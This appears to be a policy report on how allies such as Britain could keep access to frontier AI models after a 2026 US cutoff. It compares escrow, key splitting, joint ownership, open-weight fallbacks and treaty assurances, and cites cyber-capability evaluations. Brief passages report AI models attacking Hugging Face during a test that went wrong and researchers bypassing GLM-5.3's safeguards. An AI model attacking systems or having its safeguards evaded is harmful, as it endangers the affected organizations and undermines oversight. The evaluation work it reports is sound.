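American law briefly included a standard for letting allies hold frontier weights. On January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes its terms.

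The rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That was about five times the computing used to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figures. Exporting such weights to any country required a license. The rule did not cover models with published weights, however large. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so its scope would have narrowed each time a stronger open model came out.

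Organizations based in 18 allied countries and partners could receive covered weights without a license. The list included Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and Germany, but not Poland or India. Officials would normally refuse a license for organizations based elsewhere.

An allied recipient had to certify that it would not pass the weights to anyone based outside the listed countries. From January 2026, it would also have had to store them in a facility that met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries could work with the weights whatever their nationality. The June 2026 order made no such exception, even for Anthropic's own engineers.

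The rule also applied to models produced outside the United States with advanced chips under American control, and to fine-tuned versions. If a British agency had received a model and retrained it on British secrets, American law would still have governed where the agency could send the result.

The rule favored allies that wanted custody. It showed that the US government was open to permitting it and specified the kind of building and staff an ally would need, though it did not oblige any developer to hand over a model. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

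The withdrawal removed both the license requirement and the allied exception. A requirement can return much faster than an exception, so an ally is not necessarily better off without either. When a license requirement returned by letter in June 2026, Britain had no written exception to invoke. A country negotiating for custody now would need its own assurance from Washington, and could reasonably propose the 2025 conditions as the starting point.

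### Escrow

Some arrangements would give an ally the weights only if something went wrong. In software escrow, which is common in business, a vendor deposits its source code with a third party. The third party releases the code to the customer if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. A developer could deposit encrypted weights in the same way.

The hard part of an escrow arrangement is agreeing on when the agent must release the weights. Bankruptcy is easy to verify, but an ally cares more about having its access cut off, and the agent may then have to release the model just when the US government has forbidden it. An agent in New York would obey the US order, while one in London might follow the contract. However, American officials would see depositing the weights in London as little different from giving them to Britain.

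They might accept a deposit in London if the key stayed elsewhere. American export rules generally don't count sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export as long as nobody there can decrypt it, so the export would occur when the key was handed over. An ally would therefore want a license for handing over the key when it signed the agreement, though the US government could still revoke the license before anyone used it.

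The length of the waiting period also matters. If the contract released the weights after 30 days without service, the June cutoff would have ended 12 days too soon to trigger a release. With a 14-day period, the release would have been due on June 26, the day the Commerce Department restored access for selected American partners. A shorter period protects the ally better but increases the risk that a technical failure or an honest safety recall will release the model by accident. The contract could exempt safety recalls, but the US government cited safety as its reason in June, so someone would have to judge whether the reason was genuine.

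A deposit also has to be current and complete. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, so a copy deposited in the summer would have been out of date by the autumn. The agent should confirm that each deposit is the model the ally uses, for instance by decrypting it on an isolated machine and comparing its answers with those from the API. Otherwise, the ally may find during a crisis that a file is missing. The ally also needs chips ready to run the model, since it would struggle to buy 5,000 of them during a dispute with Washington.

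### A key in three parts

An escrow agent is a single target for a court order, a bribe or a burglary. Governments could avoid this by splitting the key among themselves so that none of them can open the file alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Take a key that is just the number 42, which any two of three governments should be able to recover. The developer picks another number at random, say 17, and uses both to define a line:

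f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

The last part means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The United States gets the value at x = 1, which is 59. Britain gets the value at x = 2, which is 76, and Japan gets the value at x = 3, which is 93. The key is the value at x = 0, which the developer gives to nobody.

Two points determine a line, so any two governments can work back to the key:

- Britain and Japan subtract 76 from 93 to get a slope of 17. Two steps back from Britain's value is 76 − 34 = 42.
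- The United States and Britain subtract 59 from 76 and also get 17. One step back from the American value is 59 − 17 = 42.
- The United States and Japan are two steps apart, so they divide 93 − 59 = 34 by two to get 17, and again reach 42.

A government with only one share learns nothing about the key. Britain knows that the key plus twice the slope leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 97. A key of 42 with a slope of 17 fits, as does a key of 50 with a slope of 13. Each of the 97 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits, and all slopes were equally likely. A real key would be a 256-bit number, and a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ would replace 97. To require three governments instead of two, the developer would add a term in x², because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

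The mathematics is secure, but the governments still have to agree on who holds the shares. In this example, Britain and Japan could open the model against American wishes. The United States might insist that its share always be required, but that would give it a veto, and the arrangement would not protect the allies against an American cutoff. A compromise would be to give shares to seven allies and require any five to open the model. The US government would then have to trust that five allies would agree to open it only in a real emergency.

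Splitting the key protects the weights only until someone decrypts them. Once Britain and Japan combine their shares, whoever runs the computer can read and copy the weights, and neither government can undo this by taking back its share. The ally could restrict decryption to locked hardware, but it would then depend again on the chipmaker and on whoever approves the software. The other governments must also trust that the developer handed out genuine shares.

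Belfield discusses multiparty control, a related idea that applies to chips instead of files. Chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. If engineers applied this to inference, each party could refuse any new job, so its veto would last beyond the first decryption. The chips would need this feature built in, and Belfield expects the necessary research to take time. For an ally that fears a cutoff, multiparty control could also be worse than a split key, since any one government could stop the model.

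### Owning a model together

Allies could also help pay for a model and own part of it from the start. Belfield argues for this, as do Abecassis and colleagues, for the same economic reason. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, so countries that share the cost each pay less for the same result. They disagree about whether the United States should take part.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter program, in which a country's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would secure them. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the other partners, who could leave if they were unhappy.

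The partnership could run the trained model centrally and offer members an API, which Belfield considers safer against theft and misuse. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would fine-tune the model and serve local users. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to nuclear power stations. Inspectors check that the power stations don't divert the uranium, and the partnership would likewise have to monitor the licensees to stop them from copying the model or training it to do dangerous things.

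Membership alone would therefore not protect an ally from a cutoff. Under the central API, the United States could end access as quickly as it did in June 2026, although it would be cutting off a co-owner that had paid for part of the cluster. A licensed body that held the weights would be in a much stronger position. Even if Washington canceled its license, the model would still be on its machines, and the dispute would be about whether the ally's government enforced the cancellation.

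Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to build a model without the United States or China. They propose collective governance and guaranteed access for members, and want the partnership to avoid computers located abroad or owned by foreign companies. No outside government could then withhold the weights, because the members would have produced them.

The difficulty is getting enough money and chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer is running, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. One of these would match Woodward and Rogoyski's standard training cluster for 2026, but a year later. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to such projects, about what Abecassis and colleagues project the single leading cluster of 2028 will cost. They accept that the partnership could not match American spending in the short term, and rely on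 better research choices to make up part of the difference.

Belfield considers an alliance without the United States a second-best option, useful mainly for giving allies bargaining power. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, so the United States has reason to include them. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection and might not join a project that the US government opposed. Belfield rates a US-led alliance highly for legitimacy and safety, but expects it to be harder to achieve than a purely private or purely American project.

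Either partnership would have to decide how many members hold a full copy. If ten countries each had one, and each had a 2% chance of a foreign state stealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18%. If one country held the only copy, the other nine would depend on it much as they now depend on the United States. A split key could help, since every member could store an encrypted copy and several governments would have to agree before anyone decrypted another copy.

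A partnership that excludes the United States might need American permission to share its own model if it trained the model on American-designed chips. Under the 2025 rule, weights made abroad with such chips were subject to American licensing. The exception would have let the 18 listed countries exchange these weights freely, but a partnership that admitted Poland or India would have needed American permission before sending either country a copy.

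## What an ally keeps after a cutoff: a worked comparison

An ally that loses access to a frontier model can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips indefinitely, without any special arrangement. Privileged access is therefore worth only what it adds to an open-weight model, so the comparison has to start with how good open-weight models are.

### How far behind the fallback is

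*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a public closed model reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

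The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next open release. An ally with a frozen copy of a closed model needs to know how long open models take to match that copy. By Raschka's dates, they took 64 days to match Fable 5.1 and up to 148 to match Fable 5, which was released on June 9. Three months is a reasonable middle value, but the ally should plan for anything from two months to five.

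Other estimates vary more. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a range of 2.2 to 9.8 months. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. A ministry with unusual work may therefore have a fallback that is further behind than the headline estimates suggest.

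In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covered older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On 70 short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, but that result suggests an ally would notice the gap most in long agent tasks.

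The fallback is at least cheap. At advertised prices, one long attack attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an ally could make up for some failures by trying again.

### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the original Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments.

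The first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to reading and writing its memory to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

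In the second experiment, the testers used The Last Ones, the 32-step company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven.

These numbers somewhat overstate what an ally would lose by switching. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The evidence is also limited, because Moonshot's hosting of the model allowed the testers only a few experiments. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

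The results also became outdated quickly. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single eight-chip server with about 800 gigabytes to spare.

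The best general fallback may not be the best for cyber defense. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. An ally probably needs to keep both Kimi and GLM ready.

Defenders have already used open-weight models against a real attack. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong in July, Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fight them off. But attackers can download open-weight models too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

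Woodward and Rogoyski say the open-weight fallback is more capable than people commonly assume, and also more politically exposed. The two leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an ally that refused to run Chinese models would have to use Ergo, which is about six months behind.

### How a frozen model ages

The research group METR measures progress by time horizon. Its testers record how long skilled people take to finish each task and then give models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much less than ten hours to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

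In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If that continues, a model that was at the frontier t months ago and has not changed since has this share of the frontier's horizon:

2^(−t/3.6)

That is 56% after three months, 32% after six and 10% after twelve.

The frozen model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer models. The best public models in November could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A copy frozen then could still do so a year later, when the newest models would manage about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A ministry that uses its model to translate letters would hardly notice the gap, but a cyber agency that wants to search an entire operating system for flaws would be far behind.

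The formula uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for railway signals. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that horizons at 80% reliability are shorter but also grow exponentially, so a frozen model may fall behind at a similar relative rate under the higher standard. The formula also relies on METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff found none of the results useful. If models' judgment improves more slowly than their coding, a frozen model will fall behind more slowly at work that depends on judgment.

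The pace may also change, so the 10% figure is only a rough guide. It assumes more than three further doublings in a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which would leave a frozen model with 22% of the frontier's horizon after a year. There is also evidence for a faster decline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes another METR study, which found that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

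### How long frozen weights beat the fallback

An ally with a frozen model needs to know when open-weight models will overtake it. That depends on three numbers, all in months:

- L is the time open-weight models take to match a public closed model.
- m is the granted model's lead over public closed models when the developer first released it to the ally or other selected users.
- d is the model's age when the cutoff comes.

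Count time from the cutoff. The model came out at month −d. Public closed models match it m months after that, at month m − d, and open-weight models need another L months. The frozen copy therefore stays ahead of the fallback for

L + m − d months.

If the answer is zero or less, the fallback was already at least as good on the day of the cutoff, and the ally's only loss was the trouble of switching.

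For general work, a frozen copy of a public model released one month before the cutoff stays ahead for two months (L = 3, m = 0, d = 1). Slow updates can eliminate that lead. If an ally received a new version every six months, its copy would be three months old on average, so its average lead would be zero.

For cyber defense, the example is a restricted model that is also one month old. L is 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range. A reasonable value for m is two months, roughly the time between April, when the first partners got Mythos Preview, and June, when Fable 5 reached the public. The frozen copy then stays ahead for 7.5 months.

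That may be too generous. With the same values, Mythos Preview would have had a lead of 8.5 months from its release, yet Fasano and colleagues described an open model, GLM-5.3, with similar skills after about five months. They did not say that the two were equal, so GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker. The calculation may also count the same lead twice. If the measured gap already counts restricted models as part of the closed frontier, m should be zero, and the answer drops to 5.5 months. An ally would be wise to plan on five to eight months.

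METR's doubling time affects the size of the lead but not its length. On the day of the cutoff, the general model's time horizon would be about 1.5 times the fallback's, and the cyber model's about 4.2 times. The cyber figure is only illustrative, because METR does not specifically measure hacking.

### One cutoff, six arrangements

In this comparison, the US government orders developers to stop serving one ally for a year, and the developers obey. The ally has one of the six arrangements. If that arrangement provides a model, the ally has the one-month-old models from the two cases. It has tested Kimi and GLM on its own two eight-chip servers, and its only other chips are those its arrangement required. Its government is willing to keep using whatever it holds, even if Washington objects.

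A day after the cutoff, an ally with reserved API capacity has no access to the frontier model. If it was running 50,000 agents, its two servers can carry on the work of about 160, at the rate assumed earlier. It can rent more chips, even from American companies if the order covers only closed models, but it will compete with everyone else for them. An ally with fine-tuning rights on the developer's machines has the same problem and must also tune a new model on its saved examples.

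If the ally had only early access for evaluators, no working service stops, and the testers keep their findings.

A classified variant keeps working if the ally's own staff run it, but may stop within hours if the developer runs it. An on-premises copy of Gemini shuts down after half an hour if it is connected, but keeps running if it is disconnected. An ally with custody of the weights sees no change, and can still serve all 50,000 agents if it bought enough chips.

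Three months after the cutoff, open-weight models have overtaken the frozen general model, whose time horizon is now about 83% of theirs. An ally with custody would do best to move its general work to the open-weight fallback, which the API customer has used since the second day. But the frozen cyber model still has about 2.4 times the fallback's time horizon, so a country that holds one can find flaws that its neighbors cannot, provided that its locked machine has survived every restart and repair.

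By then the ally with fine-tuning rights has probably finished retuning and testing an open-weight model. The evaluators turn to new open releases because their findings on closed models are getting old.

After a year, every ally that can switch to the fallback has done so. The frozen cyber model has about 42% of the fallback's horizon, and the frozen general model has about a seventh. A locked machine has also gone a year without security patches. An ally with custody can retrain its copy, but would usually get more from retraining a newer open-weight model.

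After a cutoff, the ally is left mostly with what it acquired while it had access. Chips bought to run a secret copy of Claude will run Kimi just as well, and an ally that owns 5,000 of them is in a much better position than one that spent the same money on tokens. Trained staff, test questions and tuning data also keep much of their value.

### What would change the result

Special tuning would help a frozen model stay competitive longer. A variant trained on Icelandic law or British military doctrine might beat a newer general model at that work well after the formula predicts it would fall behind. But if the ally kept the training examples, it could use them to tune the fallback too, and the frozen model's advantage would then last only until that tuning was finished.

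Restrictions on open models would make privileged access much more valuable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot close a model again after publishing its weights, so an ally would keep the copies it had. But if no better open models followed, a frozen frontier model might stay ahead of those copies for years. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

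The pressure remains, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks of security checks, and Moonshot also trimmed its model, so open releases may lose their best cyber skills first. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate as well as a security one.

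A wider gap would have a similar effect. If L were nine months, in line with the private benchmarks, the general model's lead would last eight months instead of two. For an ally that refused Chinese models, it would last about five. The gap may also shrink. Mozilla found that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models cannot keep improving faster indefinitely if their developers are partly learning from closed models, but for now the trend weakens the case for paying a high price for custody.

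### The six forms side by side

The table scores how much of each loss an arrangement restores while access lasts, from 0 for nothing to 3 for most of it. These scores are judgments, as are the entries marked J in the last three rows. The on-premises scores assume a disconnected machine. The 2 for early access reflects skills in testing. Custody gets a 1 for income and influence only if the ally may sell access to the model. The classified variant gets a 1 for use, but a defense ministry would score it higher.

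| | API capacity | Early access for evaluators | Fine-tuning rights | Classified variant | On-premises | Custody of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the best models | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Assurance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Freedom to adapt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Skills and knowledge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Income and influence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Who can end it | Developer, cloud company or US government | Developer, or US government by request | Developer, cloud company or US government | Developer, US government or the ally's own security officials (J) | Google, if connected; otherwise an expired license or lack of parts (J) | Nobody without the ally's help (J) |
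| How fast | Seconds to hours | When the next model comes out | Seconds to hours; about three months if the base model retires | Hours if the developer runs it, otherwise months (J) | 30 minutes if connected, otherwise months or years (J) | No recall; general lead gone in about two months, cyber lead in five to eight (J) |
| What still works | Finished answers and software repairs | Findings, testing tools and skills | Training examples, scoring programs and tests | The installed copy, if the ally runs it (J) | The disconnected model, until a restart, license or part fails (J) | The whole model, which the ally can retrain |

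## What could make a promise of access credible

Most forms of privileged access are worth having only if the developer and the US government keep their word for years. Both face what economists call a commitment problem, because they may mean their promises today and still gain by breaking them later, for instance if chips run short or a trade dispute worsens.

Britain ran into this problem with nuclear missiles. In 1960 the United States agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, a missile it was developing for bombers, and Britain canceled its own missile, Blue Streak. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration canceled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. Washington had not set out to disarm Britain, but by then Britain had gone more than two years without a program of its own to fall back on. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had to bargain hard to get Polaris submarine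 missiles instead.

### How an ally's position weakens

An ally that relies on American AI weakens its position in much the same way. Its researchers emigrate or take other jobs, it spends its money on tokens instead of chips, and its ministries build their software around one developer's products. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. On those figures, a group that trusted American promises for two years before starting would have to spend about $900 billion. As building its own model gets more expensive, the United States can break its promise with less risk of losing the ally as a customer.

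A supplier state that weighs its interests will keep its promise as long as

F + R > G

where F is the value of the assets that it and its companies would forfeit by withdrawing access, R is the future revenue and cooperation they would lose, and G is what they would gain. An ally can try to raise F or R. It can also lower G by preparing a good fallback, because a threat to cut off access extracts fewer concessions from a country that can manage without it.

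The inequality assumes that someone in Washington compares its two sides. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody did in June. In that account, officials worried about domestic cybersecurity used export controls because no other tool was as quick, and they did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, a larger penalty would have done little to deter them, but a rule requiring them to consult allied governments first might have helped. Allies therefore need different protections against deliberate and careless withdrawals of access.

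### Written commitments and notice

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defense supplies. Under these assurances, the US government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where it could and offer remedies when it could not. Woodward and Rogoyski also want the packages of chips, cloud services and models that Washington is promoting abroad to include guarantees of continuity and rights to buy a fallback.

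How long such an assurance lasts depends partly on its legal form.

| Form | Who makes it in the United States | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president | After the notice period in the text, often six or twelve months |
| Executive agreement | The president, without a Senate vote | The president | After the notice period in the text, if it has one |
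| Memorandum of understanding | Leaders or departments | Either side, since it is usually not legally binding | At once |
| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress | Usually months or longer |

Even a treaty promising access could be ended. President Carter ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan on a year's notice without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress. In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate consents or Congress passes a new law, but no court has tested that restriction. A treaty would give an ally a better chance of advance notice and would embarrass a president who broke it, but no court in London could order Anthropic to turn a model back on.

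The legal form also matters less than whether both sides still want the deal. The Polaris sale rested on a 1963 executive agreement, which the two governments later extended to Trident missiles and which is still in force. The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum from September 2025, stalled within months when American negotiators linked it to trade disputes, including one over food standards. Leicht had thought much of the deal pointed in exactly the right direction.

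Any of these documents would probably let the United States act at once in a security emergency. The June order cited security, so a notice period with that exception would not have helped Britain. An ally might do better to accept immediate suspensions but limit how long they last. A suspension could expire after 14 days unless American officials had explained their reasons to the allied government in confidence, and a short list of bodies, such as AISI and the National Health Service, could keep their access in the meantime. Under that rule the June order could have lapsed on June 26, four days before the Commerce Department lifted it. That is a small gain, but the rule would also have set an end date, which the order lacked. Washington could accept such a clause more easily than a ninety-day notice period, because it could still cut off access to a dangerous model immediately.

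The AUKUS export exemptions offer a model for the list. Since September 2024, approved organizations in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to trade many military items without applying for a license each time. The US State Department keeps a list of technologies that the exemptions do not cover, and Congress required Britain and Australia to have export controls comparable to America's before the exemptions took effect. A similar standing permission for AI would settle in advance who counts as a trusted user. The Commerce Department had to work this out in two weeks in June, and did so only for organizations in the United States. The State Department could still add an item to the excluded list, so the permission would mainly protect allies against delay and being left out by accident.

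Allies have a much vaguer promise so far. Security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on August 25 and 26, 2026, and committed to deeper collaboration with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They set no deadline, named no models or users, and offered no remedy. They also promised to work with companies, which is different from one government promising another not to interfere.

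Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, and by late September the White House had reportedly asked two developers to make AISI wait for American testers. It would be hard to show that either step broke the pledge, because nobody had defined "timely". The ministers did discuss which features of a model might call for government scrutiny. If they turned that discussion into published criteria, Britain could hold Washington to them.

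### Missiles and uranium

An ally depends less on promises if it holds a stock of what it needs. Britain owns its Trident missiles, which it draws from a pool in Georgia that it shares with the US Navy. It fits them with British warheads and carries them on British submarines, and the prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But the missiles go back to Georgia for maintenance, and in 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated that the force would last months rather than years without American cooperation.

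An AI agreement could build in a similar delay of months. A state that knows it cannot disable the missiles overnight has less reason to threaten to do so, and its ally has time to negotiate. The nearest equivalent for AI is a disconnected machine with approved spare servers and fixed dates for maintenance and each new version of the model. A missed date would warn the ally of trouble while its current version still worked.

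Countries with nuclear power stations have a backup source of uranium that neither buyer nor seller controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that can hold 90 tons, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country may buy from it if its normal supply has failed, it cannot find another on the market, and it complies with the agency's safeguards against building weapons. The agency's head applies criteria that its board approved long before any dispute, so a government that wants to punish the buyer has little chance to change them.

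Escrow of model weights could borrow those release rules, but stored models go out of date, unlike stored uranium. By the previous section's estimates, a frozen copy of a public model stays ahead of open-weight models for about two months, and a frozen copy of a restricted cyber model for five to eight. A supplier state could therefore defeat an escrow agreement by blocking the next deposit, even if it left the existing one alone. Chips lose their value much more slowly, so they are better to stockpile.

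### Data centers in exchange for access

Leicht proposes giving American companies a financial reason to maintain an ally's access to frontier models. The ally would offer them attractive terms for building data centers, including cheap or guaranteed electricity, and in return they would sign contracts to always supply it with those models. If a company broke its contract, the ally could cut the power to its data center, leaving it with an expensive idle building. Leicht expects that if the US government ordered the companies to break their contracts, they would lobby hard against the order.

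Cheap electricity alone would not attract many companies, since power makes up only about 7% of a large data center's annual costs. A quick grid connection is probably worth more, because a company short of chips loses revenue every month a site waits. Local opposition to data centers in the United States may also help allies attract them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which that opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months, although they note growing resistance in other countries too.

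The owner of a site loses a lot only if the power stays off for a long time. Epoch AI's figures put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $7.6 billion a year, so a year without power would cost the owner roughly that much. Eighteen days, the length of the June cutoff, would cost about $375 million. The American government was prepared to shut down Anthropic's two best models worldwide, so a loss of that size is unlikely to have changed its mind. The decision might have been harder if several sites, owned by several of the largest technology companies, had been at risk.

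The ally would also be punishing a company for obeying its own government. Worse, the data center's owner may not be the model's developer. If Washington ordered Anthropic to stop serving Britain, cutting the power to a Microsoft data center would hurt a company that had promised nothing about Anthropic's models. The contract would have to bind both companies, and few cloud companies would accept responsibility for a developer they do not control.

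Ministers might also hesitate to carry out the threat, because British hospitals and banks would be using the same building. A better clause would let the ally rent part of the site at cost if it lost access to frontier models. By Woodward and Rogoyski's ratios, one gigawatt can power more than 550,000 advanced chips. The 5,000 needed to run 50,000 agents would take up less than 1% of the site, and the ally could run an open-weight model on them the day after losing access. This would alarm investors much less than a power cut or a seizure, and it would reduce what Washington could gain from a cutoff. The American owner could honor the clause only if Washington tolerated it, so the ally should have its own staff trained to run those servers.

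The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in offering itself as a host. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The chips still come from American companies and remain subject to American law. The Emirates got a great deal of computing power, but limiting their ties with China left them fewer alternatives if the United States changes its mind. Britain already meets many of those conditions, so it would find them easier to accept but would have less to offer by agreeing to them.

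### Bargaining as a group

*Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank IPPR, describes two camps in the debate over Britain's dependence on American models. One holds that Britain cannot compete and should negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on more countries than just the United States and to build technology that others depend on. IPPR leans towards the second camp but doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint (a product that nobody can easily do without) on its own, even after ambitious reform. It recommends that Britain manage this dependence together with other middle powers, which could become indispensable by pooling what they have.

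These countries have leverage as a group. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, Taiwan has chip factories, and companies in Japan, South Korea and Germany supply much of what those factories need. Leicht told Reed that advanced AI will also need factories, laboratories and clinical trials before it can cure a disease or build a robot, and that many allies are good at running these.

Using the leverage is harder. If the Netherlands stopped shipping chipmaking machines, Dutch workers would suffer first, and Washington could withhold the American parts that the machines contain. The United States can also make a separate offer to one member of the group. Leicht's example is a package of data center investment and export exemptions for Britain, which ministers might well accept. If each member independently had a 90% chance of turning down such an offer, a group of five would have a 59%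 chance of staying complete, and a group of ten would have a 35% chance. Losing a member that makes the chip machines would hurt the group far more than losing one that contributed only goodwill, so a few countries that control real bottlenecks would probably bargain better than a long list of signatories.

*The Moonshot* suggests a partial remedy in which members commit most of their money, staff and computing capacity in a form they cannot take back if they leave. This would work better for a joint company than for a joint threat. For bargaining, members could agree that any exemption one of them wins applies to all, so that Washington would gain less by dividing them.

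*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer in Britain, argues that the allies' real leverage is America's need for them in its competition with China. It says they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. It also says they should be willing to side with China if America refuses, because otherwise Britain could only plead for access.

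An ally's threat to turn to China is weaker than it looks for now. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so allies can use them without changing sides, and the American models they would give up are better. If British ministers made the threat, American officials would also have a much better reason to withhold frontier models from Britain. The threat gets stronger if China overtakes the United States or stops publishing its best weights, because China could then offer allies something they could not download.

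The same post makes the more unusual proposal of binding the United States by training future American systems to refuse to attack allied countries, and perhaps to ensure that allies keep equal access to frontier AI. A promise built into the system would not depend on the next president. But the United States could retrain or replace the system, and to rule that out it would have to permanently hand over political and military power. The post concedes that Americans might consider this insane and that allies would struggle to verify it. Allies could still ask to see the rules that developers write for models in American military use.

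### Keeping the ability to train

The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service after that. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a capability the whole world depends on, its allies will duplicate it because they never fully believe that state's assurances. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, since private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

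Galileo also shows that contributing to a joint project does not guarantee continued access. Britain helped pay for and build the system, then lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the European Union. And satellite navigation was far cheaper to duplicate than frontier AI. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their systems, which have remained useful for many years.

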